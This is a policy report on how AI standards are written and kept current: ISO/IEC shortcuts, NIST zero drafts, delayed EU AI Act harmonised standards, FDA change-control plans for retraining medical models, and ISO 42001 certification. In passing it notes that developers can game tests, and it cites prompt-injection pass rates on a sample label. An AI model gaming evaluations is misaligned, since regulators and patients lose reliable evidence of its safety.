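ISO and the IEC have several ways to publish standards faster. In a fast-track procedure, an existing standard skips the usual drafting stages and goes to a vote by the national bodies. Another procedure lets an outside organisation submit its own specification. This procedure is called Publicly Available Specification, which is also the name of a lighter type of document that committees write themselves. The 2026 rules replace the fast track and the joint technical committee's procedure for outside specifications with a single Adoption Process.

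Skipping the drafting stage saves about two years of the old 36-month plan. But drafting is when experts from other countries and companies can most easily change the text. If they first see it as a finished document, they can comment and vote against it, but they have little chance to propose a different approach. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this lighter scrutiny increases the risk of corporate capture, in which companies write the rules to suit themselves. They also think the shortcuts are still slow compared with AI development. If translation, voting and publication take a year, as they did under the old plans, task length doubles three more times at the four-month rate.

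The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to save time before the formal process begins. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project to help standards bodies reach consensus more quickly and to bring more people into the work (ANSI, *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development*, 2025). NIST collects views on a topic and turns them into a "zero draft", a preliminary standard that is as thorough as possible. After further public comment, it submits the result to a standards body. Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, explains in the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people involved in AI standards had repeatedly asked for some standards as soon as possible and for a wider range of expertise.

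*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first zero draft. NIST released it in July 2026, 16 months after the launch. Comments were open until 16 September, and NIST described the next revision as "possibly final". The zero draft may save a standards body months of drafting, but the body then still has to take up the text and put it through its own procedure, including votes.

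NIST's other initial topic is testing and evaluation, where methods change faster than in documentation. That draft is further behind and is still a detailed outline. The wider consultation gives people a chance to comment on drafts, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees from civil society said that only full participation in the committees would give them meaningful influence.

### Leading edge and trailing edge

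Roberts and Ziosi recommend dividing the work between the formal standards bodies and faster partners, such as engineering consortia and government AI institutes. The formal bodies would handle "trailing-edge" issues, which are well-established problems on which experts largely agree, such as how an organisation should manage risk. Their partners would handle "leading-edge" issues, which involve new risks and methods that are still developing, such as how to test the latest models for a dangerous ability. ISO has been moving in this direction since the 1990s. Roberts and Ziosi do not think shortcuts can solve the problem, because a standards body that gives up careful consensus loses the quality that makes governments trust it. They also reject the idea that newer organisations should replace the formal bodies altogether.

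For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to test a model before release, keep the results and name the person who decides whether to release it. A government institute would publish the tests and replace them as they stopped being useful. This could work for FrontierMath, because developers would still have to test their models after it became saturated.

The partners would need close ties for this to work. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, have formal links to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found the committee's relationships with the government AI institutes weak. A reference to one dated edition of a test goes out of date with the test, but a reference to whatever edition is current lets the partner change what companies have to do without a vote by the national bodies. Because the partners work closely with AI developers, this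 arrangement also has some of the same risk of capture as the shortcuts. The risk is smaller when a government institute writes the tests than when an industry consortium does.

Legislatures face much the same choice and are not obviously faster. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) assessed eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria for adaptability. Where the laws scheduled reviews, these typically came every three or five years, and only the European Commission could start a revision. Schrepel recommends keeping fundamental principles in the law itself and putting technical thresholds in secondary rules that can change quickly. The EU partly did this with its AI Act, leaving much of the detail to standards, which then arrived late. Slow standards committees are therefore not a reason to put the same detail in a statute, but moving it out of the statute helps only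 if someone else can write it faster.

### Do process standards last because they demand little?

Defenders of formal standards argue that general process standards age slowly because they describe how an organisation should work and leave the technology out. Roberts and Ziosi rely on this argument when they recommend process and management standards to ISO. The history of 42001 gives it some support. The committee had a nearly complete text by the end of 2022, just as chatbots were becoming a mass product, and Amazon Web Services, Infosys and Anthropic have all since obtained certificates. Anthropic announced its certificate in 2025, and the 2023 text still applied after Claude was writing most of the company's merged code.

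But a standard can also last because it rules out very little. 42001, for instance, does not prescribe a risk-management process. Suppose a company's engineers used to review all new code, and now an AI model reviews it first. The company can rewrite its procedure, record its reasons and keep its certificate. An auditor can object if staff ignore the new procedure, which is a real check, but has much less basis in the standard for objecting that the procedure itself is too weak.

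The best-known durable process standard is ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, which many companies used to help them comply with the EU's data protection law. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) favour more AI standards, but in *Position* they doubt that this success will carry over to AI. ISO/IEC 27001 governs how a company manages security, and the aims of security are fairly stable. An AI model's behaviour can vary with prompts and surroundings that nobody tested at certification. Wasi and colleagues conclude that AI also needs standards for what the deployed product does, the kind of standard that goes out of date fastest.

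General standards already cover part of what the leading developers need. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared international risk-management standards with frontier AI safety frameworks and found both agreement and differences.

A process standard could require more without naming a technology that will soon be out of date. A duty to "consider the risks of significant changes" requires almost nothing of a company. A stricter duty might require the company to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities before a new model gets access to the company's own code, and to withhold that access until a named manager has approved the results. This duty would still make sense after several generations of models, and an auditor could easily tell whether the company had complied. It would also be much harder to get through a committee, because companies could see the burden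 it would place on them and their opposition could prevent consensus. Existing process standards may therefore be undemanding more because committees need consensus than because the text has to stay general. If so, the reply holds for stricter process standards, which committees could write but seldom do.

### Standards with versions

Wasi and colleagues accept that a fixed and detailed standard can fall behind as AI changes, but argue that good design can prevent this. They propose a "nutrition label" for AI, a machine-readable file that accompanies a system wherever a company sells it. The file would list the system's version, purpose, data sources, test results and monitoring arrangements in a common format, and each country would apply its own legal limits to the contents.

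Wasi and colleagues divide their design into separate modules, so a committee can revise the part on bias without touching the part on data sources. Each module has numbered versions, as software does. The standard sets the outcome a system must achieve and leaves the method to the developer. Outsiders can inspect the text and suggest improvements. They add that without a common standard, companies are also slowed down by having to document the same system differently for each country.

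The paper includes a sample label for a program that ranks job applications, and its entries would become outdated at very different rates. One entry sets a 24-hour limit for alerts. Another requires the program to stop ranking applicants and only summarise their documents if something goes wrong. Both would remain useful with a far better model, although a faster system could do more damage in 24 hours. The label also gives a pass rate of 93% on tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. That figure depends on the attacks testers knew about when they evaluated the program in January 2026. The label's format can stay the same for years while some of its numbers become outdated within months.

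Wasi and colleagues admit that companies would tire of frequent new versions and have to renew their certificates again and again. They suggest publishing major versions every few years and updating modules for particular fields more often. The core of the standard would then change about as slowly as an ISO standard does now, so their proposal relies on the modules to keep up with AI.

Wasi and colleagues' timetable is not fast either. They expect large public buyers to start requiring the labels within one to two years, and the big cloud companies to settle on one format in about three. ISO and the IEC might ratify it in four to five years, though Wasi and colleagues call this an upper bound and say the labels could work without ratification. At a four-month doubling time, task length would grow at least 4,096-fold before then. They reply that standardisation moves at the pace of purchasing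 cycles and formal approval, not of model development, which is probably true but is also what the critics complain about.

The modules would be only as good as the tests in them, even if a committee updated them every month. Developers can game a test or build one with errors. Wasi and colleagues describe the current methods for measuring prompt injection, social bias and changes in an agent's behaviour as fragmented and underdeveloped, and call for public money to improve them. They warn that without better measures, the labels could lead to "compliance theater".

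## What happened when the EU made its AI law depend on standards?

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before the standards meant to supply its technical detail existed. The Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, education, public benefits and border control, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Articles 9 to 15 apply to the *provider*, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep documents and logs, inform users, make human oversight possible and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment, so a high-risk system that keeps learning must meet the same articles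 as one that stays fixed.

None of these articles contains an error rate or a test method. Article 40 leaves those to harmonised standards. Systems that meet the standards can be presumed to conform to any of Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that without such standards, assessors would have to judge each provider's evidence afresh, with little basis for comparing cases. Providers of biometric identification systems may also assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards, but they need an outside body if there is no standard to apply.

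Under Article 41, the Commission can write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline or deliver a text that neglects fundamental rights, and if no harmonised standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal soon. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. But the Commission would need the expertise to write them, and according to Hennessy and Mügge in *European standardization in flux*, a shortage of such expertise is one of the main reasons legislators delegate to standards bodies.

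### Human oversight and accuracy, from law to draft

Article 14 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to define this duty. Its clauses, which the German standards body DIN lists in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follow the article closely.

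| What Article 14 asks for | Matching clauses in the draft standard |
|---|---|
| Overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Support for interpreting outputs; training material |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | A separate functional requirement for each of the three |
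| Overseers can stop the system safely | Transition to a safe state |
| Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification | Technical prevention of unreviewed matches; independence and competence of the reviewers |

An annex maps the standard's clauses to the Act. Bisconti and Galisai describe this mapping as the core of the legal arrangement. Consultants appointed by the Commission check it. If the mapping is vague, the presumption of conformity weakens and providers face a greater risk of litigation.

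The draft also covers matters that Article 14 leaves out, including how quickly a person must be able to react and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event. This is useful for fast systems, because a person who can't approve each of a thousand decisions a second can still examine a sample of them later.

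How demanding the standard is will depend on how assessors check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a given setting. With a checklist, an assessor might check whether a company has told the overseer that people tend to overtrust AI. An experiment would involve giving the overseer some wrong outputs and counting how many got through. Of the two clauses on automation bias, the one on awareness is near the checklist end of the range, since a company could satisfy it with a slide in a training course, and the one on testing is near the experiment end.

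The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, is also responsible for part of the work. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the deployer's tasks under the Act include carrying out the oversight measures and suspending use if risks arise. The draft therefore has clauses on which measures a provider may leave to the deployer and how much risk may then remain.

The draft on human oversight took a long time to reach this stage. In 2024 a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency, and comments on it closed that November, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body. In March 2026 *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the ISS catalogue, listed a new project that covered transparency and human oversight but not logging. By August human oversight had its own draft, and the German public had until 7 October to comment on it, according to the DIN notice.

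Work on accuracy is further behind. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the same series. The DIN entry for that part still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its abstract now describes a standard on transparency. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as that project's start date, two days after the accuracy requirement was originally due to apply.

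### The missed deadline and the postponement

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) dates from December 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The final request went to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). It covered ten subjects, and the work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the two organisations' committee on AI. For the first year, its members drafted standards for a law whose wording could still change. The Commission then had to revise the request to match the final Act. An early version of that revision, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, dates from January 2025, and the standards were due that August.

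The standards had not arrived by October 2025, when the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency steps. They allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard directly after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual final vote, and to hand the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. This saved months, but skipping the final vote removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry, and using a small group means fewer people take part in the drafting.

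The Commission also proposed to postpone the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as a reason for the delay in its second recital. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The duties for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

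The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, came out at about the same time, as CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its public enquiry had run from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission then cited the standard in the *Official Journal*, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. On 2 December, the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described it as the first harmonised standard under the Act, and it appears to have been the only one.

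The standards bodies' catalogues show the progress of the other standards, including CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* on logging, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | Article | State in early December 2026 | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Published in July, cited in October | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management | 9 | German public comment closed on 11 November | DIN |
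| Logging | 12 | At enquiry since May, 15 months late; publication forecast for May 2027 | CEN |
| Transparency | 13 | Draft edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight | 14 | German public comment closed on 7 October | DIN |
| Accuracy | 15 | Separate project begun in August | DIN |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | At enquiry since May, nine months late | CEN |

The one cited standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. A provider can use it to show that its quality management system complies, but still has no harmonised standard for the behaviour of the AI system itself.

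### Why were the standards late?

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an analysis from June 2026, argues that lawmakers left the substance of their rules to technical specifications and that nobody then wrote specifications to match the systems in use. It rejects the usual explanation, which blames the speed of the technology. The argument has considerable merit, because many high-risk systems score or sort people, which computers have done for decades. The Dutch tax administration, for example, used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No standard specified what error rate was acceptable or how staff should review the results, and the difficulty of writing one had little to do with the latest models.

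The timetable was also unrealistic. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission itself puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years. It gave CEN and CENELEC 27 months to cover ten subjects in a new field. The two figures may count from different starting points, but that would not explain so wide a gap. EN 18286 took 41 months from the request to its citation, which was longer than the request allowed but faster than average.

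Bisconti and Galisai look for the cause in AI itself. A standard needs a method that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, and several features of AI get in the way:

- The same model can give different outputs for the same input. A laboratory can suppress this by fixing the random seeds and the software versions, but then it is no longer testing the system under the conditions in which people use it.
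- Behaviour depends on data, which the provider often did not collect and cannot fully document.
- Benchmarks often reward surface patterns, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance.
- Models change after launch, and repeating the full evaluation after every change may cost too much.
- Engineers seldom have an explanation of a model's inner workings that would count as proof of safety.

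They propose to solve the first problem by redefining reproducibility. A laboratory would measure a property such as the error rate under fixed conditions, vary those conditions in a controlled way and check that the result stays within stated limits. It would report the variance along with the score. A provider would also define in advance which changes require a new evaluation. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, an EU project that supports standards experts, lists Bisconti as "chair" among the people involved in the transparency draft, so he has an interest in showing that standards can work. But he and Galisai are open about the obstacles, and someone who wanted to promote standards would have little reason to exaggerate them.

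Their account fits the order in which the drafts advanced. The quality management draft, which doesn't require measuring the model, came first, and the accuracy draft, which is almost entirely about measurement, came last. The account explains logging less well, because recording events in a computer system is routine engineering, yet that draft reached enquiry 15 months late. Logging shared a document with transparency and human oversight until 2026, so it may have had to wait for those harder topics.

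Disagreement over values probably slowed some of the work too. Product safety law normally deals with matters such as electric shock, where nearly everyone wants the same outcome. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so its standards raise the kind of moral question that Roberts and Ziosi found in work on fairness. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of how much bias to allow in a system. It is hard to establish how much delay such disputes caused, because work in progress is confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and most of the people Hennessy and Mügge spoke to would talk only off the record.

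More than 1,000 experts take part in JTC 21, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee, so a simple shortage of people is not a convincing explanation. But Just Security calls standards bodies underfunded for the task, and too few of the volunteers may have time to draft. The scarcest people, in its view, are those who know both engineering and law. Engineers ask how a system fails and how to test it, while lawyers ask who is responsible and what a person can challenge. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee, and Article 15 requires one that is accurate and robust. The Act does not settle which requirement should give way if nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate system.

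Just Security considers this vocabulary gap the part of the problem institutions are least able to address. Its examples illustrate the gap but don't measure its effect on the timetable. The human-oversight draft suggests that experts can at least partly close the gap, since its clause on infeasible real-time intervention deals with a closely related conflict, but the experts needed more time than the Commission had allowed. The short deadline and the unfinished law are enough to explain why nearly every draft was late, and the difficulty of measuring AI explains which drafts are the latest.

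The original dates would have slipped even if the standards had been ready on time. The Omnibus also attributes the delay to the member states, which were slow to set up their supervisory authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

### Providers fill the gap

Just Security argues that while the standards are missing, the companies subject to the law decide what it means. For example, a government agency might buy AI to screen benefit claims for fraud. No standard defines an acceptable rate of false accusations or adequate human review, so the agency or its supplier writes a document describing how it handles each. If the system accuses the wrong people, courts and regulators have no benchmark except that document, so they judge the product by its provider's own standard.

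American employment law offers a precedent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities, but the method for proving such a disparity came from federal guidelines written in 1978 for paper-and-pencil tests. Nobody has issued equivalent guidelines for machine learning, so companies that sell hiring tools now answer the open questions themselves.

For the EU, the argument describes a risk more than an established fact. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has yet had to judge a provider's compliance with them. Meanwhile, providers can use the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which gives practical recommendations "pending the approval" of the harmonised standards. Following it does not give providers a presumption of conformity, but a regulator can compare a provider's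 own document with it.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that the finished standards can only partly close the gap. JTC 21 writes *horizontal* standards, which apply to AI in every sector. Such a standard can prescribe how to measure an error rate but not how high the rate may be, because a rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai want sector-specific profiles to set the thresholds. A profile for medical triage, for example, might set minimum rates for correctly identifying sick patients and healthy ones. The Omnibus calls for further standards for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, to be based on the harmonised standards already cited under the AI Act. Only one has been cited so far. Until someone writes the profiles, the agency that screens for fraud will have an agreed way to count its false accusations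 but will still choose the limit itself.

### Who controls the rule-writers?

When lawmakers delegate this much, the people who draft the detail gain political power. Objections to this kind of delegation helped defeat Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died in 2025. The bill left its key terms to later regulations, and critics complained that they could not judge a law whose rules did not yet exist. The EU passed its Act and now has to control the private organisations that draft the standards, which it does not run.

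Hennessy and Mügge examined how the Commission does this, using more than 50 documents and ten off-the-record interviews. The Commission has some hard powers. EU law recognises only three organisations as authors of European standards, and the EU could withdraw that recognition. The Commission writes the request, pays part of the organisations' budgets and decides whether to cite the result. It complained that some multinationals had gathered more votes than whole groups of stakeholders, above all at the telecommunications standards body ETSI. The EU then changed the law in 2022 so that only national standards bodies may take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

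But once the organisations have accepted a request, the Commission may not formally interfere with the content. It has relied on persuasion for the AI Act. It told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, that its officials were following the work "much more than usual". Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had objected to drafts that departed from the Act. Hennessy and Mügge could not verify this claim and treat it with caution. They also warn that if the Commission presses too hard, it could damage the independence that gives European standards their credibility.

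The Commission has less influence over ISO and the IEC, whose texts JTC 21 often builds on. European law gives trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses a right to join CEN-CENELEC committees. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. To join an ISO or IEC committee, these groups need the consent of its national members, and some committees have turned unions and small businesses away. A clause that companies agreed on in an ISO committee can therefore reach Europe before these groups have seen it.

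Corporate Europe Observatory believes that large technology companies have captured the European process as well, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the case, including Corporate Europe Observatory's argument that the Commission failed to ensure a balance of interests. The charge of capture is hard to prove or refute because the standards bodies do not have to disclose who drafts the standards and do not publish the minutes of their meetings.

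The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025 by asking the Commission about its role in monitoring the work and requesting to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied that it was not responsible for how the standards were drafted, according to MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*. That is formally correct, but officials attend the meetings and a citation has legal effect. In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for public access to the documents. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, though an Ombudsman's request is not binding.

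By then the Commission had proposed a wider reform. Its October 2026 proposal would place new transparency duties on the standards bodies, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other organisations contribute where the need is urgent. It would also make the finished standards free to read. According to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, free access would cover about 3,650 harmonised standards and follows court rulings that treat standards cited in EU legislation as part of EU law. DIN now charges at least 105.20 euros for the draft on human oversight.

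The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, which is meant to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. CEN now forecasts the standard on logging for May 2027, four years after the original request for AI standards.

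## Can a certificate stay valid for a system that keeps changing?

Ordinary certification works only if the product in use still matches the one the assessor examined, so sceptics doubt it can work for self-adapting systems. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on AI and machine learning in medical devices, describes the same assumption in traditional validation, where a regulator approves a system once and expects it to stay unchanged throughout its life.

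Regulators usually re-examine a product after a significant change. AI medical devices that went through the most common American procedure in 2024 had a median wait of 151 days, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). In that procedure, called 510(k), the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before it got an answer about the last one.

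Most companies avoid the problem by not letting their models learn after approval. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes AI medical devices on the market as generally locked once a regulator has authorised them. Locking keeps the certificate accurate, but the device can still perform worse when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

There are three ways to let a system change without certifying it again each time. A regulator can approve the changes before they happen, an assessor can certify the company instead of the product, or the company can maintain an argument that the system is safe and revise that argument as evidence comes in.

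### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulation has the most developed version of advance approval. In December 2022 Congress wrote the *predetermined change plan* into law. The plan lists future changes to a device and the tests each must pass, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it along with the device. A change that follows the plan needs no further approval, even if it would otherwise have required a new application.

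FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, divides a plan into three parts, which the December 2024 edition describes in detail. Suppose a company sells a classifier that checks chest scans for signs of lung cancer and wants it to retrain itself every month on scans from the hospitals that use it.

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change. The company would explain what kind of new scans the classifier will learn from, how often it will retrain, whether every hospital gets the same version, and whether software or a person puts the change into effect.
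- The *modification protocol* covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes a pass mark, fixed in advance. For example, a new version might have to detect at least 135 of 150 known cancers without wrongly flagging too many healthy patients. The test scans must be ones the model has never trained on, and FDA wants them to come mostly from other sites than the training data.
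- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks. Monthly retraining might make the classifier better at common cancers and worse at a rare one, so the company could add a separate pass mark for the rare one.

FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each of which the company can test. These can include retraining to improve performance and accepting scans from another make of scanner. But the device must keep its intended use, so the lung classifier could not begin to diagnose heart disease under its plan, even if it did well in tests. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application, so the company can't lower the pass mark without one when a version fails.

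The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs the updates automatically. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that companies limit what an automatic update may do.

If a company departs from its plan, FDA generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. But the company runs the tests and keeps the results. If it later applies to make another change, it should summarise the updates it has made, and FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. FDA has in effect approved a rule for accepting changes, and relies on the company to apply it honestly.

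One company has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of ill patients the test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the protocol also called for comparing the two versions in each subgroup of patients.

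Such plans are still uncommon. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. All 168 were in FDA's middle risk class, so these figures don't cover the most dangerous devices. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* describes a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that found a much lower share, 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. If both teams had counted in the same way, 28 of those 43 plans would date from 2024, leaving only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together, so the teams probably used different definitions or records.

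The most recent count is closer to the higher figure. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's review of one quarter, found that 12 of 86 newly authorised AI devices referred to a plan. Twelve of these authorisations came through a shortened 510(k) procedure for changes to a company's own device, and the changes included new model outputs and new groups of patients. A company would find it hard to anticipate many such changes and to describe and test them in advance, which may help explain why plans have not replaced ordinary applications.

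### Twenty updates and one test

A test that is good enough for one update can be too weak for a long series of them. Suppose the lung classifier's retraining has gone wrong, perhaps because a hospital has been mislabelling its scans, and every new version detects only 85% of cancers when safe use requires 90%. Given 150 scans that show cancer, each version will find about 128 on average, but has about a 5% chance of finding at least 135 and passing.

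Patients are safe only if every one of these versions fails. If the results are independent, the chance that 20 unsafe versions all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. With monthly updates, the company would more likely than not release an unsafe version within two years, even though each test had a 95% chance of catching it.

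The assumption that every update is unsafe is pessimistic. If each update had only a one in ten chance of being unsafe, the chance of releasing at least one unsafe version would fall to about 10%. The test results are often not independent either. If the company uses the same 150 scans every month, versions with the same fault will tend to pass or fail together. This makes a bad release less likely overall, but once one faulty version has passed, the next will probably pass as well. Reusing the scans can also make the test less reliable. If engineers adjust the training after each failure, they may end up with a classifier that does well on those 150 scans but has not improved on other patients' scans.

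Several measures reduce the risk:

- A larger test makes luck less important. With 300 cancers and the same 90% pass mark, an 85% version has about a 0.7% chance of passing, and the chance over 20 updates falls to about 13%.
- A second test, on different patients and with the same 5% error rate, would let through only 0.25% of unsafe versions if the two were truly independent. Over 20 updates that adds up to about 5%.
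- A limit on attempts costs almost nothing. If retraining has to stop after three failures in a row until a person has found the cause, an unsafe version has only three chances to pass, and the risk falls from 64% to 14%.

A strict test also fails some safe versions by chance. A version that detected exactly 90% of cancers would fail the 150-scan test more than 40% of the time. The company would need a classifier that performed well above the minimum, or it would keep stopping for faults that didn't exist.

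The company's choice of baseline also matters. If each version only has to come within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 92% to 82% without any version failing the test. FDA guards against a similar drift between products. A maker that claims its device is equivalent to one with a change plan must compare it with the version FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The maker can use an updated version only after FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

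Afdideh and colleagues tried out a fixed reference in AEGIS, a system that decides whether a retrained model may replace the current one. They trained a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and retrained it ten times. Each time they tested it on the same 4,067 patients, whose data they had set aside. AEGIS approved the first five retrained versions, which used data from a single hospital. The researchers then introduced problems on purpose.

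One later version detected 70.2% of cases, above the 66% minimum but 2.1 points below the original model's 72.3%, and AEGIS sent it to clinicians for review. The next version detected 69.7%, and AEGIS approved it. A fixed reference therefore did not guarantee that clinicians would review every decline of that size.

In the final round, badly corrupted data cut the detection rate to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the model. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, fell only from 0.922 for the original model to 0.912 for the corrupted one. It reflects how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones (1 is perfect). A plan with a pass mark based only on that measure could have released a model that missed more than half of sepsis cases. Afdideh and colleagues chose conventional models and illustrative thresholds, so their trial is evidence about the decision rules, not about how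 well AEGIS would protect real patients.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

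The lung classifier could therefore retrain every month in Europe too, if the company had planned for this before the first assessment. If the classifier also began to use patients' medical histories, which nobody had planned, and became less accurate, the company would need a new assessment.

The Act gives much less detail than the American guidance on what a plan should contain. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider assesses conformity itself, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes. Afdideh and colleagues write that the definition of a substantial modification remains unclear and that the EU does not yet have an equivalent of the FDA's plan. European medical-device authorities and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have begun to issue joint guidance.

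Until the rule is clearer, a provider could write that its model "will improve with experience" and claim to have foreseen any later change. A harmonised standard could prevent this by requiring the provider to state how far each planned change may go and which test it must pass. This would put into practice Bisconti and Galisai's idea of deciding in advance which changes need re-evaluation.

Sometimes a customer changes the system. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for it. This rule identifies who is responsible, but a customer that has only connected a new tool may not realise it has become a provider.

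### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, which usually changes more slowly than its models. To meet the standard, an organisation decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover, then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society. An annex lists controls, including testing systems before release, monitoring them in operation and logging events. The organisation must record which controls it applies and justify leaving any out.

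An outside certification body then examines the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that people follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Roberts and Ziosi noted a lack of public data on adoption, so it is hard to tell whether holders such as Anthropic and Infosys are typical.

Such a certificate stays valid when a new model comes out, but a buyer learns little from it about that model. Suppose the maker of the lung classifier holds a certificate and releases a version that misses a fifth of cancers. If the company tested that version under its own procedure, recorded the result and had an authorised manager accept the risk, an auditor might find nothing wrong, because the standard doesn't specify a detection rate. Auditors also work from samples and may never look at the files on this product. The company may even have excluded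 the division that makes it from the certificate's scope.

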